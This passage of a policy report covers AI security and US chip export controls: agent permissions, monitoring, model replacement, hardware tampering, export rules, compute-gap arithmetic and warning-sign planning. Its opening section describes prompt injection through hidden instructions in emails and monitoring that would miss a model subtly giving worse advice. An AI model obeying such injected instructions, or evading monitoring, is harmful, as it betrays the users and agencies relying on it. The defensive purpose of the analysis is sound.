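Restricting what the model can do is the most useful control, because it limits the damage from faults the tests missed. Suppose attackers send an agent 50 emails with hidden instructions, and each email independently has a 1 per cent chance of working on a secure model and a 12 per cent chance on an insecure one. The chance that at least one works is 39 per cent for the secure model and 99.8 per cent for the insecure one. Even the secure model is too risky if a single success would let an attacker redirect benefit payments. The agency's chatbot should be able to read the published rules but not send email, open personal files or change a payment. These limits won't stop it from giving someone wrong advice.

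Next, the agency can monitor the chatbot by logging its answers, having staff review a random sample of them, and blocking unexpected network connections. This would catch a model that suddenly tried to send out files, but probably not one that gave slightly worse advice to a small group of people. Detailed logs contain sensitive data, so the agency has to protect them too.

Finally, the agency needs a plan for replacing the model, including a second model it has already tested on the same work. It may have to switch for political reasons that have nothing to do with a security flaw. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Alibaba released its latest flagship Qwen model without the weights, and that in October 2026 China's commerce ministry proposed export restrictions that could cover "world-leading" models. Copies users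 had already downloaded would keep working, but they might not get better versions.

Pressure can also come from Washington. Anysphere told the committees it would explore phasing out Chinese models because of "geopolitical risk", according to Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor*. Anysphere also has a commercial reason to drop them, since its owner, SpaceX, makes the competing Grok models.

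The committees compare Chinese AI with Huawei's telephone equipment. Congress had to set up a $5 billion programme to remove equipment from Huawei and ZTE, years after a House committee warned about it. Replacing a model is usually cheaper because no equipment has to be taken down from masts. But the committees say it can take months, and the new model might share a library or a poisoned dataset with the old one.

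An agency with little money should start with the inventory and restricted permissions, because these measures don't require better scanners and work equally well against sabotage and carelessness.

### Chips, firmware and power equipment

The same seven controls apply to hardware, although testing is harder and replacement takes longer. Hardware has been tampered with before. Documents leaked by Edward Snowden and published in 2014 showed that the NSA had intercepted American-made network equipment on its way to foreign customers and installed spying devices. In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoors in its H20 chip. Nvidia denied building any, and neither side published evidence that would settle the matter.

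For hardware, the inventory is a list of serial numbers, and the provenance record shows who held each part between factory and data centre. Buyers can make targeted tampering harder by taking parts from general stock, so nobody in the factory knows where a particular chip will go.

Signatures protect firmware, the built-in software that runs first when a device starts. A server can refuse to start if its firmware lacks the manufacturer's signature. This check catches altered firmware installed by a courier, but not malicious firmware signed by a dishonest manufacturer or by someone who has stolen the signing key.

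Testing a chip for hidden changes usually destroys it. In 2023 German researchers removed the layers of several chips, photographed them with an electron microscope and compared the pictures with the original designs. They found 37 of 40 deliberate changes. But a buyer would need the manufacturer's confidential design to make this comparison, and could examine only a few chips. If 1 per cent of a shipment were altered, destroying ten chips would give about a 10 per cent chance of finding an altered one.

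Restricting access is more practical. Most servers contain a small separate computer that lets administrators restart or repair them remotely, and its firmware can control the whole server. Operators should keep this computer on an isolated network and investigate any attempt it makes to contact an outside address. An altered chip could still miscalculate or stop working when it receives a signal, so an operator who suspects this needs spare machines from another supplier.

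In power equipment, too, it is hard to tell a deliberate weakness from an ordinary feature. In May 2025 Reuters reported that American experts had found undocumented communication devices, including cellular radios, in some Chinese-made solar inverters and batteries. Inverters convert current from solar panels or batteries into the kind the grid uses. Manufacturers have legitimate reasons to connect to them remotely, such as installing updates, and nobody has publicly shown that these devices were there for sabotage. But Reuters also reported that someone in China had disabled inverters in the United States and elsewhere in November 2024, apparently in a commercial dispute, so some equipment could be switched off from abroad, whatever the radios were for.

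Transformers have fewer electronic parts, and the most obvious targets are the controllers and sensors attached to them. In 2019 the American government diverted a large Chinese-made transformer to a national laboratory for inspection. It has never published the findings, which would have helped other buyers whether or not the laboratory found tampering. Without them, a data-centre operator can still put the transformer's controller on an isolated network or buy a controller from a different manufacturer. Both are much faster than waiting years for a new transformer.

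## What export controls can and cannot do

Export controls forbid the sale of listed goods or technology to named countries or buyers, or require a licence for it. Since October 2022, the United States has applied them to sales to China of AI chips and the machines that make them, to keep Chinese developers from training and running more powerful AI.

### How the controls work

Chips are a good target for export controls because very few companies can make the best ones. Nvidia designs most of them, TSMC manufactures them in Taiwan, and three companies make nearly all of their high-bandwidth memory. Only ASML, in the Netherlands, builds the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon. 80,000 Hours notes that the American and Dutch governments have kept those machines out of China since 2019. Chinese factories therefore have to print the finest patterns with older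 machines, exposing the same layer several times. Each extra exposure takes time and can ruin the chip.

The US government can control the export of chips made in Taiwan because its rules also cover goods that foreign factories produce with American technology. Nearly every advanced chip factory uses American tools or design software.

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) decides which chips need a licence mainly by their total processing performance (TPP). TPP is how many trillion operations a chip can do per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H100 does about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its TPP is about 15,800.

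Chipmakers can design a chip to fall just under any fixed limit. The 2022 rule also limited how fast a chip could exchange data with other chips, so Nvidia slowed that connection and sold the resulting chip, the H800, in China. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on about 2,000 of them. In October 2023 BIS replaced connection speed with performance density (total processing performance divided by the chip's area), according to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023). After that change, a company couldn't escape the controls by selling many small, efficient chips instead.

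### Four years of changes

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | First broad controls on AI chips and chipmaking tools for China |
| October 2023 | Performance density added, and licences required for 43 countries |
| December 2024 | Controls on high-bandwidth memory and more chipmaking tools |
| January 2025 | Biden administration publishes a worldwide licensing system, the AI Diffusion Rule |
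| April 2025 | Trump administration requires a licence for Nvidia's H20 |
| May 2025 | It announces that it will not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule |
| July 2025 | It agrees to license the H20 after all |
| January 2026 | BIS begins considering H200 sales case by case |
| November 2026 | Nvidia stops shipping the H200 to China, and BIS limits renting abroad |

The earlier steps are in two rules, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) and its *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024). The second Trump administration mostly loosened the controls until the autumn of 2026. When it dropped the Diffusion Rule, it kept the older limits on China and warned that using Huawei's Ascend chips risked breaking American law, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues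 Compliance Guidance* (2025).

Nvidia designed the H20 chip to stay within the 2023 export limits. It has about 15 per cent of the H100's arithmetic speed but faster memory, which makes it much better at running models than at training them. In August 2025 Nvidia agreed to give the American government 15 per cent of its H20 revenue from China. Beijing then discouraged Chinese companies from buying the chip.

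The H200 is a much bigger concession, since it matches the H100's arithmetic speed and has faster memory. President Trump agreed to its sale in December 2025. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) allows case-by-case approval for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The seller has to certify that it will ship China no more than half as many chips as it has shipped to American customers. An independent American laboratory has to test samples, and the buyer has to screen anyone who uses the chips remotely. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) reports that the American government also charges a 25 per cent tariff as the chips pass through the country.

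By May 2026, companies had asked to ship 3.4 million AI chips to China and BIS had approved more than 879,000, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). The Straits Times' *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026) lists 150,000 chips for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba, both of which the Pentagon considers military-backed. The approved chips could have increased AI computing power inside China by nearly half, from the roughly 1.8 million H100-equivalents that ChinaTalk counted there.

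For much of 2026, Beijing did more than Washington to keep Nvidia's H200s out of China, and most of those meant for China don't seem to have arrived. In August Beijing began admitting H200s case by case, but most of each company's allowance, thought to be up to 100,000 chips, had to stay outside the mainland, according to James (2026), *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*. About 600,000 were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of H200s and related chips to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October, then announced that it had stopped shipping them and gave no reason.

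### The limits on renting abroad

Until November 2026, a Chinese company that couldn't buy the best chips could usually rent them in another country. The October 2023 rule barred exports of advanced chips "for an entity" with its headquarters in China, but National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) points out that the rule didn't say whether this covered selling computing time. BIS had previously advised that supplying computing capacity was not subject to export rules.

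BIS now requires a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world that will provide more than 12 million TPP (total processing performance) to companies headquartered in China or another country under an American arms embargo. That is about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Data centres that share work over a network count as one. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) adds that exporters now also need licences to send these chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American companies' own data centres there.

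The 750-chip limit is low enough to prevent frontier training but not small projects. DeepSeek's V3 took about 2.8 million chip-hours to train, which 750 chips could supply in about five months. The pooled Chinese project described earlier would need 1.44 billion chip-hours, which would take the same 750 chips more than 200 years.

The rule took effect on 19 November, but operators that already served Chinese customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. The rule also exempts commercial recommender systems, the software that chooses which videos or products to show people. An operator might have trouble proving that a Chinese customer uses its chips only for recommendations.

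The rule's legal basis is also uncertain. BIS now claims that renting these chips to Chinese companies has been illegal since 2023, despite its earlier advice. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS had supported a bill to give it power over remote access, apparently because it thought it lacked that power.

Congress may tighten chip export controls. In early December, leaders of both chambers agreed to add three bills to the annual defence act, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. The AI Overwatch Act would block sales of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips to China for at least 18 months and restrict remote access. The Chip Security Act would require a way to track exported chips, and the Match Act would tighten controls on chipmaking tools. None of the bills was law yet.

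### Evidence that the controls bite

The best evidence of the controls' effect comes from Chinese production. 80,000 Hours estimates that the United States makes about 50 times as much AI computing power as China. Only about 16 per cent of Huawei's AI chips for 2026 used Chinese-made memory. The rest depended on stockpiles, smuggling or slower substitutes. The controls largely caused the memory shortage, but they didn't create the whole gap, because China was already behind in chipmaking before 2022.

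Chinese developers have also complained about the shortage. Liang Wenfeng, who founded DeepSeek, told an interviewer in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money. In August 2025 the Financial Times reported that DeepSeek had delayed a new model after failing to train it on Huawei's chips, and had gone back to Nvidia's. The report relied on unnamed sources and covers one delay at one company, but the controls are meant to cause delays like this.

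Enforcement seems to help. After the United States threatened to restrict chip shipments to Malaysia, the Malaysian government began requiring export permits, and Chinese imports of servers from Malaysia and Singapore fell by about 80 per cent. Some of that trade may have moved to other countries.

### How chips still reach Chinese developers

80,000 Hours expects that American chips will still supply about two-thirds of China's AI computing power at the end of 2027, despite the controls. ChinaTalk and Epoch AI both estimate that smugglers have brought in several hundred thousand H100-equivalents. In one case, smugglers replaced Nvidia's labels with those of an invented brand and moved, or tried to move, at least $160 million worth of chips. If each chip cost $30,000, that would be about 5,000 chips, or about 1 per cent of ChinaTalk's median estimate for all smuggling. Investigators would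 have to find many networks of that size to change the total much.

Some of the smuggled chips are very new. Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms’ remote access* reports that Blackwell Ultra chips turned up in a data centre used by China Telecom. According to the House Foreign Affairs Committee, the licence records show that Nvidia asked to sell through companies that the committee's summary calls "possible" fronts for smugglers, so their link to smuggling is still an allegation.

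Renting is a bigger source than smuggling and accounts for more than a third of ChinaTalk's total. Tencent has a deal with the American company Oracle, and ByteDance runs a cluster in Norway, but most of the rented chips are in Malaysia and Singapore. The analyst Dylan Patel said in ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION* that Malaysia had added about three gigawatts of data-centre capacity in a few years by January 2025. That was roughly what Meta had worldwide at the beginning of 2024.

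In 2025 four Chinese engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia, each with 15 hard drives of training data in a suitcase, because sending the data over the internet could have taken months. They planned to fly home with a trained model. They had rented about 300 servers, which at eight chips each is about 2,400 chips, more than three times the new limit. Shortly before BIS acted, Nvidia had told data-centre operators to get at least 51 per cent of their business from non-Chinese companies. That would still have let Chinese customers use 49,000 chips at a site with 100,000.

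Chinese companies also buy chips that fall just under the limits. In 2026 they bought more than a million Nvidia graphics cards, which are meant for gaming and design, to use for AI.

China also makes its own AI chips, though some of that output relied on evading export controls. Huawei used front companies to get TSMC to make more than 2 million of the processors that go into its Ascend chips, according to a 2025 report by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank. BIS responded with tougher rules on how factories check their customers, and tightened them again in November 2026. Without TSMC, Huawei depends on Chinese factories with older machines. The memory shortage limits its production further, and smuggled memory is unlikely to cover the shortfall.

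### How long should a sixteenfold shortage last?

Developers keep finding ways to get the same result with less compute, so a country with fewer chips can reach any given level of ability later. Suppose that the compute needed for a fixed result falls by a factor g each year. A country with R times less compute than the leader reaches that result after T years:

T = ln R / ln g

A 2024 study by Epoch AI found that the compute needed for a given performance in language models halved about every eight months, a reduction of close to threefold a year. Its range of 5 to 14 months means a yearly reduction of about 1.8-fold to 5.3-fold. Other estimates are around 6-fold, and some reach 60-fold. The highest ones describe how little compute a follower needs to reproduce an old result, and the follower may be training on data from stronger models.

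If the compute needed for a given result falls threefold a year, a 16-fold compute disadvantage delays that result by about 2.5 years. The delay is about 1.5 years if the compute needed falls sixfold a year, and about 8 months if it falls 60-fold. Released Chinese models are roughly four to eight months behind, so only the fastest rate gives a delay close to the observed gap.

The simple formula leaves out two important facts. First, the 16-to-1 figure compares countries, and no single project uses a whole country's compute. Parrack estimates that a leading American company has about 3.5 times as much as its Chinese counterpart. Second, the follower keeps adding chips while it catches up. If its compute grows by a factor k each year, the delay becomes

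T = ln R / (ln g + ln k)

Epoch AI's nine-month doubling time for newly sold chips gives an annual growth factor of k = 2.52. The last column below assumes that Chinese compute grows that fast, which may be an overestimate because export controls are meant to prevent it.

| Compute disadvantage | Yearly fall in compute needed | Delay if the follower's compute is fixed | Delay if it grows 2.52-fold a year |
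|---|---|---|---|
| 16 to 1 | 3-fold | 30 months | 16 months |
| 16 to 1 | 6-fold | 19 months | 12 months |
| 16 to 1 | 60-fold | 8 months | 7 months |
| 3.5 to 1 | 3-fold | 14 months | 7 months |
| 3.5 to 1 | 6-fold | 8 months | 6 months |
| 3.5 to 1 | 60-fold | 4 months | 3 months |

A 3.5-to-1 compute gap between American and Chinese companies would explain the observed lag without any distillation, given ordinary progress in methods. But Chinese companies do distil American models, and 80,000 Hours compares the benefit to having four times as many chips. If that were right, a Chinese company should not be behind an American one that has 3.5 times as much compute.

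At least one of the figures must therefore be wrong or incomplete. Distillation may be worth less than a factor of four, especially for skills that don't show in American models' answers. Chinese chips may do less useful work than their rated speed suggests. The measured lag may be too short, because American companies are holding back better models or the tests favour Chinese ones. Public evidence isn't enough to distinguish between these explanations.

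The formula is more useful for estimating what a change in policy would do. Halving China's compute would add about four months to the lag if methods improve threefold a year, three months if they improve sixfold, and less than two if they improve 60-fold. If the new rule removed all the rented chips, ChinaTalk's total would fall from 2.8 million to 1.8 million, adding roughly one to two and a half months to the lag. Tom's Hardware's nine-month forecast, which also assumes less copying, is near the top of this range.

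By the same calculation, if all 879,000 approved chips had reached China and none were already in ChinaTalk's count, the sales would have shortened the lag by about one to two and a half months. That could have cancelled most of what Washington hopes to gain by restricting rentals.

### The case for and against

The scarcity of AI chips gives supporters of export controls a good answer to the complaint that controls cost American companies sales. A chip that doesn't go to China goes to someone else, often an American company. Amazon has said it won't have enough computing power to meet demand in 2026 or 2027. The investment bank Jefferies forecast that the rental rule could cut Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion in the following year. But The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026) reports that Colette Kress, then Nvidia's interim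 chief executive, said total revenue wouldn't suffer because so many customers were waiting for newer chips. The supporters' argument would weaken if the shortage ended.

Supporters can also point out that compute matters after training. A country with more chips can run more copies of a model, including copies that do AI research. Two countries with equally good models could still differ greatly in how much work those models do, and a lag measured in months doesn't capture that difference.

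Critics of export controls worry most about who will supply China in ten years. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, argues that keeping American companies out of China gives the market to their Chinese competitors. Chinese developers mostly write software for Nvidia's chips. If they have to use Huawei's, they will find and fix what makes those chips hard to use, and Huawei could then sell a better product abroad. Jeffrey Kessler, who oversees BIS, defended the H200 sales on similar grounds, saying they would strengthen the American technology "ecosystem". President Trump defended sales of less advanced chips as "a good thing, not a bad thing" on the day BIS announced the rental rule, according to CBS News' *After Nvidia scandal, Commerce Department moves to curb remote access*.

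The H200 sales were a partial test of Huang's argument, and the result was not encouraging. Washington offered China a good American chip, but Beijing blocked most of the imports to protect its own industry. Critics can reply that Washington had already banned the H20 and allowed it again within four months, so no sensible Chinese official would have relied on American supply. That is fair, but it means selling chips now is unlikely to restore China's old dependence on them.

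Many of the people making these arguments have money at stake. Nvidia once asked to sell Blackwell chips to China, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*. Senator Jim Banks says the company spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists in 2025 to fight his bill to give American customers first claim on AI chips. ASML expects about 20 per cent of its 2026 revenue to come from China. David Sacks pushed to loosen limits on Nvidia's foreign sales while advising the White House, and The New York Times found that he held stakes in 449 AI-related companies. He says ethics officials approved this.

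Supporters of export controls have commercial interests too. Anthropic, which wants strict controls, competes with cheap Chinese models, and American cloud companies can buy the chips that China doesn't get. Huawei also gains when Washington or Beijing shuts Nvidia out of China.

Claims about what is technically possible deserve the same suspicion. An industry group that includes Nvidia said that tracking exported chips was untested and might not be feasible. Then in early December, with the Chip Security Act close to passing, Nvidia announced that it would require some foreign cloud companies to use its own tracking software.

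### What the controls leave untouched

Export controls slow the supply of new chips to China but can't remove the ones it already has. Those chips become a smaller share of the world's AI compute as the total grows. If the total doubles every nine months, a country whose stock stays the same loses half its share in nine months and three-quarters in eighteen. But the chips can still do as much work as before, and a quarter of those already in China would be enough for a very large training run.

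Export controls also cannot recall an open-weight model after its release. BIS had never enforced an earlier American control on exporting model weights, and the November rule removed it.

Controls are especially weak against military uses that need only a modest amount of compute. A model for sorting satellite pictures or guiding a drone doesn't have to be the best in the world. Corvino tentatively estimates that surveillance, military and industrial AI account for only 2.5 per cent of the chips in China. Even if the true share were four times as large, those users would need only a tenth of the stock. Beijing can also give its armed forces first claim on chips, so a shortage would hurt online shops and chatbots long before it hurt the army.

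| Danger | What export controls do | What helps more |
|---|---|---|
| Larger Chinese training runs in future years | Slow them | Nothing comparable |
| Thousands of AI agents attacking at once | Limit the number somewhat | Patching and monitoring |
| Attacks with models already released | Almost nothing | Patching and monitoring |
| A small, secret hacking model | Almost nothing | Defences that assume it exists |
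| Theft of American weights | Limit how widely the thief can use them | Weight security |
| Sabotage of American data centres | Nothing | Spares, backups and isolated controls |

Export controls and weight security work well together. Anyone who steals a frontier model still needs chips to run it, so a chip shortage makes the theft less valuable. But a Chinese company that can't train a comparable model has more reason to steal or distil one. If Washington tightens the controls without helping American developers protect their models, copying may erase some of the time the controls gained.

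Export controls are a useful supporting measure but a poor main one. They delay a rival's AI progress by months, which helps only if defenders use that time to repair software and protect models. For example, a power company gets no benefit from a Chinese model arriving in June instead of April if it still hasn't fixed its old controllers by June.

### Self-sufficiency and secrecy

China was trying to make its own chips long before 2022. It set up a national investment fund for semiconductors in 2014, and its 2015 industrial plan set targets for domestic production. The controls have probably sped up this effort by giving Chinese companies that once preferred Nvidia a reason to buy from Huawei, but they have also hindered it by cutting off the best chipmaking tools. So far the hindrance looks larger, since Huawei still can't get enough Chinese memory for most of its chips. That may change,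 and if China could build advanced chips without foreign tools, later controls could not limit its production.

The November rule could also make Chinese AI harder to observe. An American cloud company knows how many chips its Chinese customers rent, and sometimes roughly what they do with them. If those customers move to Huawei chips in Inner Mongolia, American officials lose that information. Strict controls thus tend to move Chinese computing to places where it is harder for outsiders to measure, so planners would have to allow for a wider range of possible capabilities.

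The records American analysts would get aren't a good enough reason to let Chinese companies rent chips without limit, because the chips would help those companies much more than the records would help the analysts. As a compromise, a licence could allow moderate amounts of computing time in exchange for identity checks and reports on large training runs. Malaysia's trade minister has said that data centres there will have to disclose their chip imports and power use, which would help even if Chinese customers left.

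Beijing can also retaliate. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures after the November rule. NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* reports that a suspension of China's ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States was due to expire at the end of that month. Chipmakers and arms manufacturers use these minerals, and a renewed ban on rare earths would affect far more industries. Washington should weigh the risk of retaliation before adding each new control. That risk is a stronger reason to avoid measures that gain a few weeks than to avoid limits on chipmaking tools, which hold back Chinese production for years.

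### What failure would look like

Export controls act slowly because companies keep using the chips they bought earlier, so a Chinese model that does well on a test doesn't show that the controls have failed. Many people concluded that they had failed when DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025. But DeepSeek had built R1 on V3, which it trained on chips that Nvidia had been allowed to sell to China before the October 2023 rule.

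Rental prices are a better test of whether chips are leaking. If the rental rule works, the price of renting an H100 in China should rise relative to the price elsewhere after February 2027. If the difference stays the same or shrinks, Chinese companies have probably found other ways to get chips, or Huawei has started to meet the demand. The comparison matters because AI agents have been pushing up rental prices in China anyway.

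The clearest sign that export controls on chipmaking had failed would be Huawei making AI chips mostly with Chinese-made memory while its output grew faster than Nvidia's. Either one alone would be weaker evidence, since the Chinese share of Huawei's memory could also rise if the company ran out of foreign stockpiles and made fewer chips.

A lag that stays at about six months would be the hardest result to interpret. Supporters could say it would have been three months without the controls, and critics could say the controls made no difference. If China's share of the world's compute fell by half over two years, the lag should grow by about two to four months, according to the calculation above. If it didn't grow, and American developers had also made distillation much harder, then compute matters less than the case for export controls assumes.

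## Setting warning signs and revising the plan

Arguments about export controls are hard to settle partly because neither side has said in advance what it expects to see. Planning assumptions are hard to test for the same reason. Chorev and Predd want leaders to be ready to adapt their plans, but officials who have spent years preparing for a strong rival can treat almost any event as a reason to continue. They are more likely to change course if they have already written down what would persuade them to.

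### A one-page record

For hacking, an American record from December 2026 might contain these entries:

- Assumption: Chinese state hackers can find and exploit software flaws as well as the best American model on sale.
- Evidence: GLM-5.3 roughly equalled Mythos Preview at building browser exploits four months after that model came out. In October a China-linked group attacked more than 200 organisations with AI tools.
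- Confidence: moderate, because outsiders have not tested any unreleased Chinese model.
- Raise it if an open-weight Chinese model completes AISI's simulated network attack in most of its runs.
- Lower it if two Chinese releases in a row trail by more than eight months on cyber tests, and investigators find no intrusion that needed a better model.
- Expires: 30 June 2027.

The evidence entry is useful when a finding turns out to be wrong. If testers later showed that GLM-5.3 had memorised the browser flaws, officials could see at once which assumptions depended on that result.

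Planners can reasonably keep an assumption about hacking for six months before revisiting it. A year is too long, because GLM-5.3's exploitation scores more than doubled in about two months, but agencies need more than a few weeks to act on an assumption before it changes.

An expiry date on a planning assumption achieves little if renewal is automatic. National emergencies in the United States lapse after a year unless the president renews them, but presidents have renewed the one Carter declared over Iran in November 1979 for more than four decades. An official who wants to renew a planning assumption should have to cite evidence gathered since the last renewal, and someone whose budget doesn't depend on the decision should approve it. If the assumption lapses, expensive or provocative measures based on it should stop, but software repairs should continue because they also help against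 criminals.

### Six signs and their innocent explanations

In 1981 the KGB told its officers abroad to watch for signs that the West was preparing a surprise nuclear attack. The signs included lights burning late at the Ministry of Defence in London and unusual activity at blood banks. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was spying for Britain, later said that he and his colleagues didn't believe an attack was coming. They reported the signs anyway because Moscow had asked for them, and the reports helped keep Moscow worried.

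A planner can reduce this danger by listing beside each sign an innocent explanation and a way to check it. The table gives examples for the American government.

| Warning sign | Innocent explanation | Check to run | Prepared action | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A new Chinese model matches the best American one on an unseen cyber test | The tasks happen to resemble public ones | A second institute writes new tasks and repeats the test | Order fast patching in federal agencies and urge it elsewhere | Director of CISA |
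| An unknown Chinese buyer gathers 100,000 advanced chips | A cloud company is buying through a subsidiary | Compare customs records, power use and satellite pictures | Hold export licences for the buyer's suppliers | Head of BIS |
| Several Chinese companies stop releasing weights in the same month | They want to sell access, or Beijing has restricted exports | Find out whether they still sell access, and test the models that way | Widen the estimate of what they may be holding back | Director of National Intelligence |
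| Dozens of leading researchers stop publishing | Their employers have become more secretive | Trace their jobs, patents and co-authors | Collect more intelligence, with no public step | Director of National Intelligence |
| Intruders carry out an attack that no public model can reproduce | Skilled people did it by hand | Give public models the same target, good tools and many attempts | Isolate similar government systems and warn companies and allies | Secretary of Homeland Security |
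| A file as large as a model's weights leaves an American laboratory unexpectedly | An engineer misconfigured a backup | Trace the file through the company's logs | Assume a rival has the model, and repair the flaws it can find | National security adviser |

Each row names one official who can respond to an alarm without waiting for a committee. That official also needs a deadline for checking the alarm and a deputy who can act at night.

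The third sign had partly appeared by the autumn of 2026. Alibaba had decided to withhold its flagship model's weights, and Beijing had proposed export restrictions. Commercial motives and a published policy explain both events well enough, so they are weak evidence of a secret project. But outsiders can no longer download and examine that model, which is a good reason to widen the estimate of what Chinese companies have.

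A single cause can also produce several warning signs. An export rule might stop companies from releasing model weights and discourage their researchers from publishing. An analyst who counted these as two independent warnings would be much too alarmed.

### What one alarm is worth

Suppose that a rival has a 5 per cent chance of making a breakthrough in any given quarter. A warning sign appears in 80 per cent of quarters with a breakthrough and in 10 per cent of the others. If the sign appears, the probability of a breakthrough is

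(0.80 × 0.05) / (0.80 × 0.05 + 0.10 × 0.95) ≈ 0.30

In whole numbers, 50 out of 1,000 quarters would have a breakthrough, and the sign would appear in 40 of those 50. It would also appear in 95 of the 950 quarters without one. So 40 of the 135 alarms, or about 30 per cent, would be real.

These rates are invented, and real planners would have to guess at them too, because there is no record of past AI breakthroughs to count. The next table shows how much the answer depends on two of the guesses, with the sign still appearing in 80 per cent of true breakthroughs.

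| Chance of a breakthrough before the alarm | Sign appears in 2% of other quarters | In 10% | In 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 29% | 7% | 4% |
| 5% | 68% | 30% | 17% |
| 20% | 91% | 67% | 50% |

Reducing false alarms from 10 per cent of ordinary quarters to 2 per cent raises the middle figure from 30 to 68 per cent. If false alarms stayed at 10 per cent, a sign that never missed a breakthrough would raise it only to 34 per cent. Planners should therefore put more effort into ruling out innocent explanations than into making each sign more sensitive.

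Adding signs creates more false alarms. If a government watches six independent signs, each with a 10 per cent quarterly false-alarm rate, at least one will appear in 47 per cent of quarters without a breakthrough (1 − 0.9⁶).

A 30 per cent probability is enough to justify actions that are cheap and easy to reverse. The government could speed up patching, put more security staff on duty, restrict copying of model weights and direct more intelligence collection at the suspected project. Suppose an emergency patching drive costs $200 million and would prevent $1 billion of damage if the breakthrough were real. The expected benefit is about $300 million, so the drive is worthwhile even though seven alarms in ten are false.

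The same probability is too low to justify a crash programme, a costly relocation of data centres or a public accusation. It is also well below the threshold for pre-emptive sabotage under the decision rules discussed earlier. Sabotage looked most attractive when the rival was ahead in AI overall, and a warning sign about hacking is very weak evidence of that.

The government should run the check before doing anything expensive. If the check is as reliable as the original sign and independent of it, a positive result raises the probability from 30 to 77 per cent, and a negative one lowers it to about 9 per cent. If the original sign and the check's result had the same cause, such as a new export rule, the check would add almost no information.

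A quarter without the sign lowers the probability of a breakthrough in that quarter from 5 per cent to about 1 per cent. Officials should record these quarters too, since a file that contains only alarms will make any rival look more dangerous every year.

False alarms can also make officials slow to respond to real ones. In spring 1973 Israel raised its military readiness after warnings of an Egyptian attack that didn't come. When Egyptian troops gathered again that October, Israel's military intelligence chief judged they were probably on exercise. Egypt and Syria then attacked. Historians disagree about how much the spring alert contributed to that misjudgment. A government can limit this effect by telling ministers beforehand that it expects about seven alarms in ten to be false, so that one false alarm doesn't discredit the system.

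### Arguing against the assumption

The people who wrote an assumption are badly placed to find its faults. American law has required intelligence agencies to arrange "red-team analysis", in which a separate group challenges the accepted view, since 2004. A red team for AI could work in five steps:

1. A month before the assumption expires, the team receives all the evidence behind it, including the classified part.
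2. Team members write down their own probabilities before they see the original analysts' figures.
3. They write one case that the assumption is too high and another that it is too low.
4. The responsible official answers both cases in writing, then renews, changes or drops the assumption.
5. Six months later, somebody outside both groups compares their forecasts with what happened.

The third step guards against a repeat of Team B in 1976, when many members already believed that the CIA was underestimating Moscow and so argued in only one direction. Appointing new members every year would also help, because a permanent opposition soon becomes predictable.

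The fifth step works only for forecasts that outsiders can check. Outsiders may never learn whether China had a secret model in June 2027, but AISI could find out whether an open-weight model completes AISI's simulated attack in most runs by then. Suppose the original analysts put the chance at 70 per cent and the red team at 40. A common scoring method squares the error, so lower scores are better. If a model does so by that date, the analysts score 0.09 and the red team 0.36. One question proves little, but after twenty or thirty the government would have some idea whose judgement to trust.

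Red teams are easy to ignore. After the 1973 war, Israeli military intelligence set up a unit to argue against the agency's conclusions. According to Israeli press reports, the head of that unit warned of a possible conflict in the weeks before Hamas attacked in October 2023, but commanders did not change their view. Requiring the official to answer the red team in writing wouldn't guarantee a better decision, but the official would at least have to read the objection and give a reason for rejecting it.

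### Faster public assessments

The first sign in the table depends on testing new models quickly. Remler wants the Commerce Department to publish a national security risk assessment of each advanced Chinese system within 72 hours of its release. By June 2026 the department had published only three assessments, each weeks or months after the model came out. Remler found that the department had finished its analysis before publication in each case, so the delay was not mainly technical.

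Testing became more frequent after that. CAISI and AISI tested Kimi K3 in the month Moonshot announced it. But CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.3, which Z.ai released in August, is dated 17 September, at least 17 days after the release. The lag in cyber is about four months, so 17 days is roughly a seventh of the time defenders have.

Three days is enough to run automated tests but not to check them properly. Small mistakes in the setup can distort the scores, as with GLM-5.2's mathematics answers, and testers may need weeks to find out whether a model has memorised their tasks. CAISI could publish provisional results with a wide range after 72 hours and a full assessment a month later. An official could start cheap repairs based on the provisional results and wait for the full assessment before doing anything costly.

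Criminals can also learn from a quick public report which free model is best at hacking. This drawback is small, because the developers advertise their scores and attackers can try the models themselves. The department could publish the overall finding at once and give the details only to defenders.

Remler also recommends a report on China's AI industry every six months, a schedule that would suit the expiry dates of planning assumptions. He wants the Energy Department to run classified attack tests on Chinese models, and the State Department to share information monthly with a core group of allies.

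### Plans and drills

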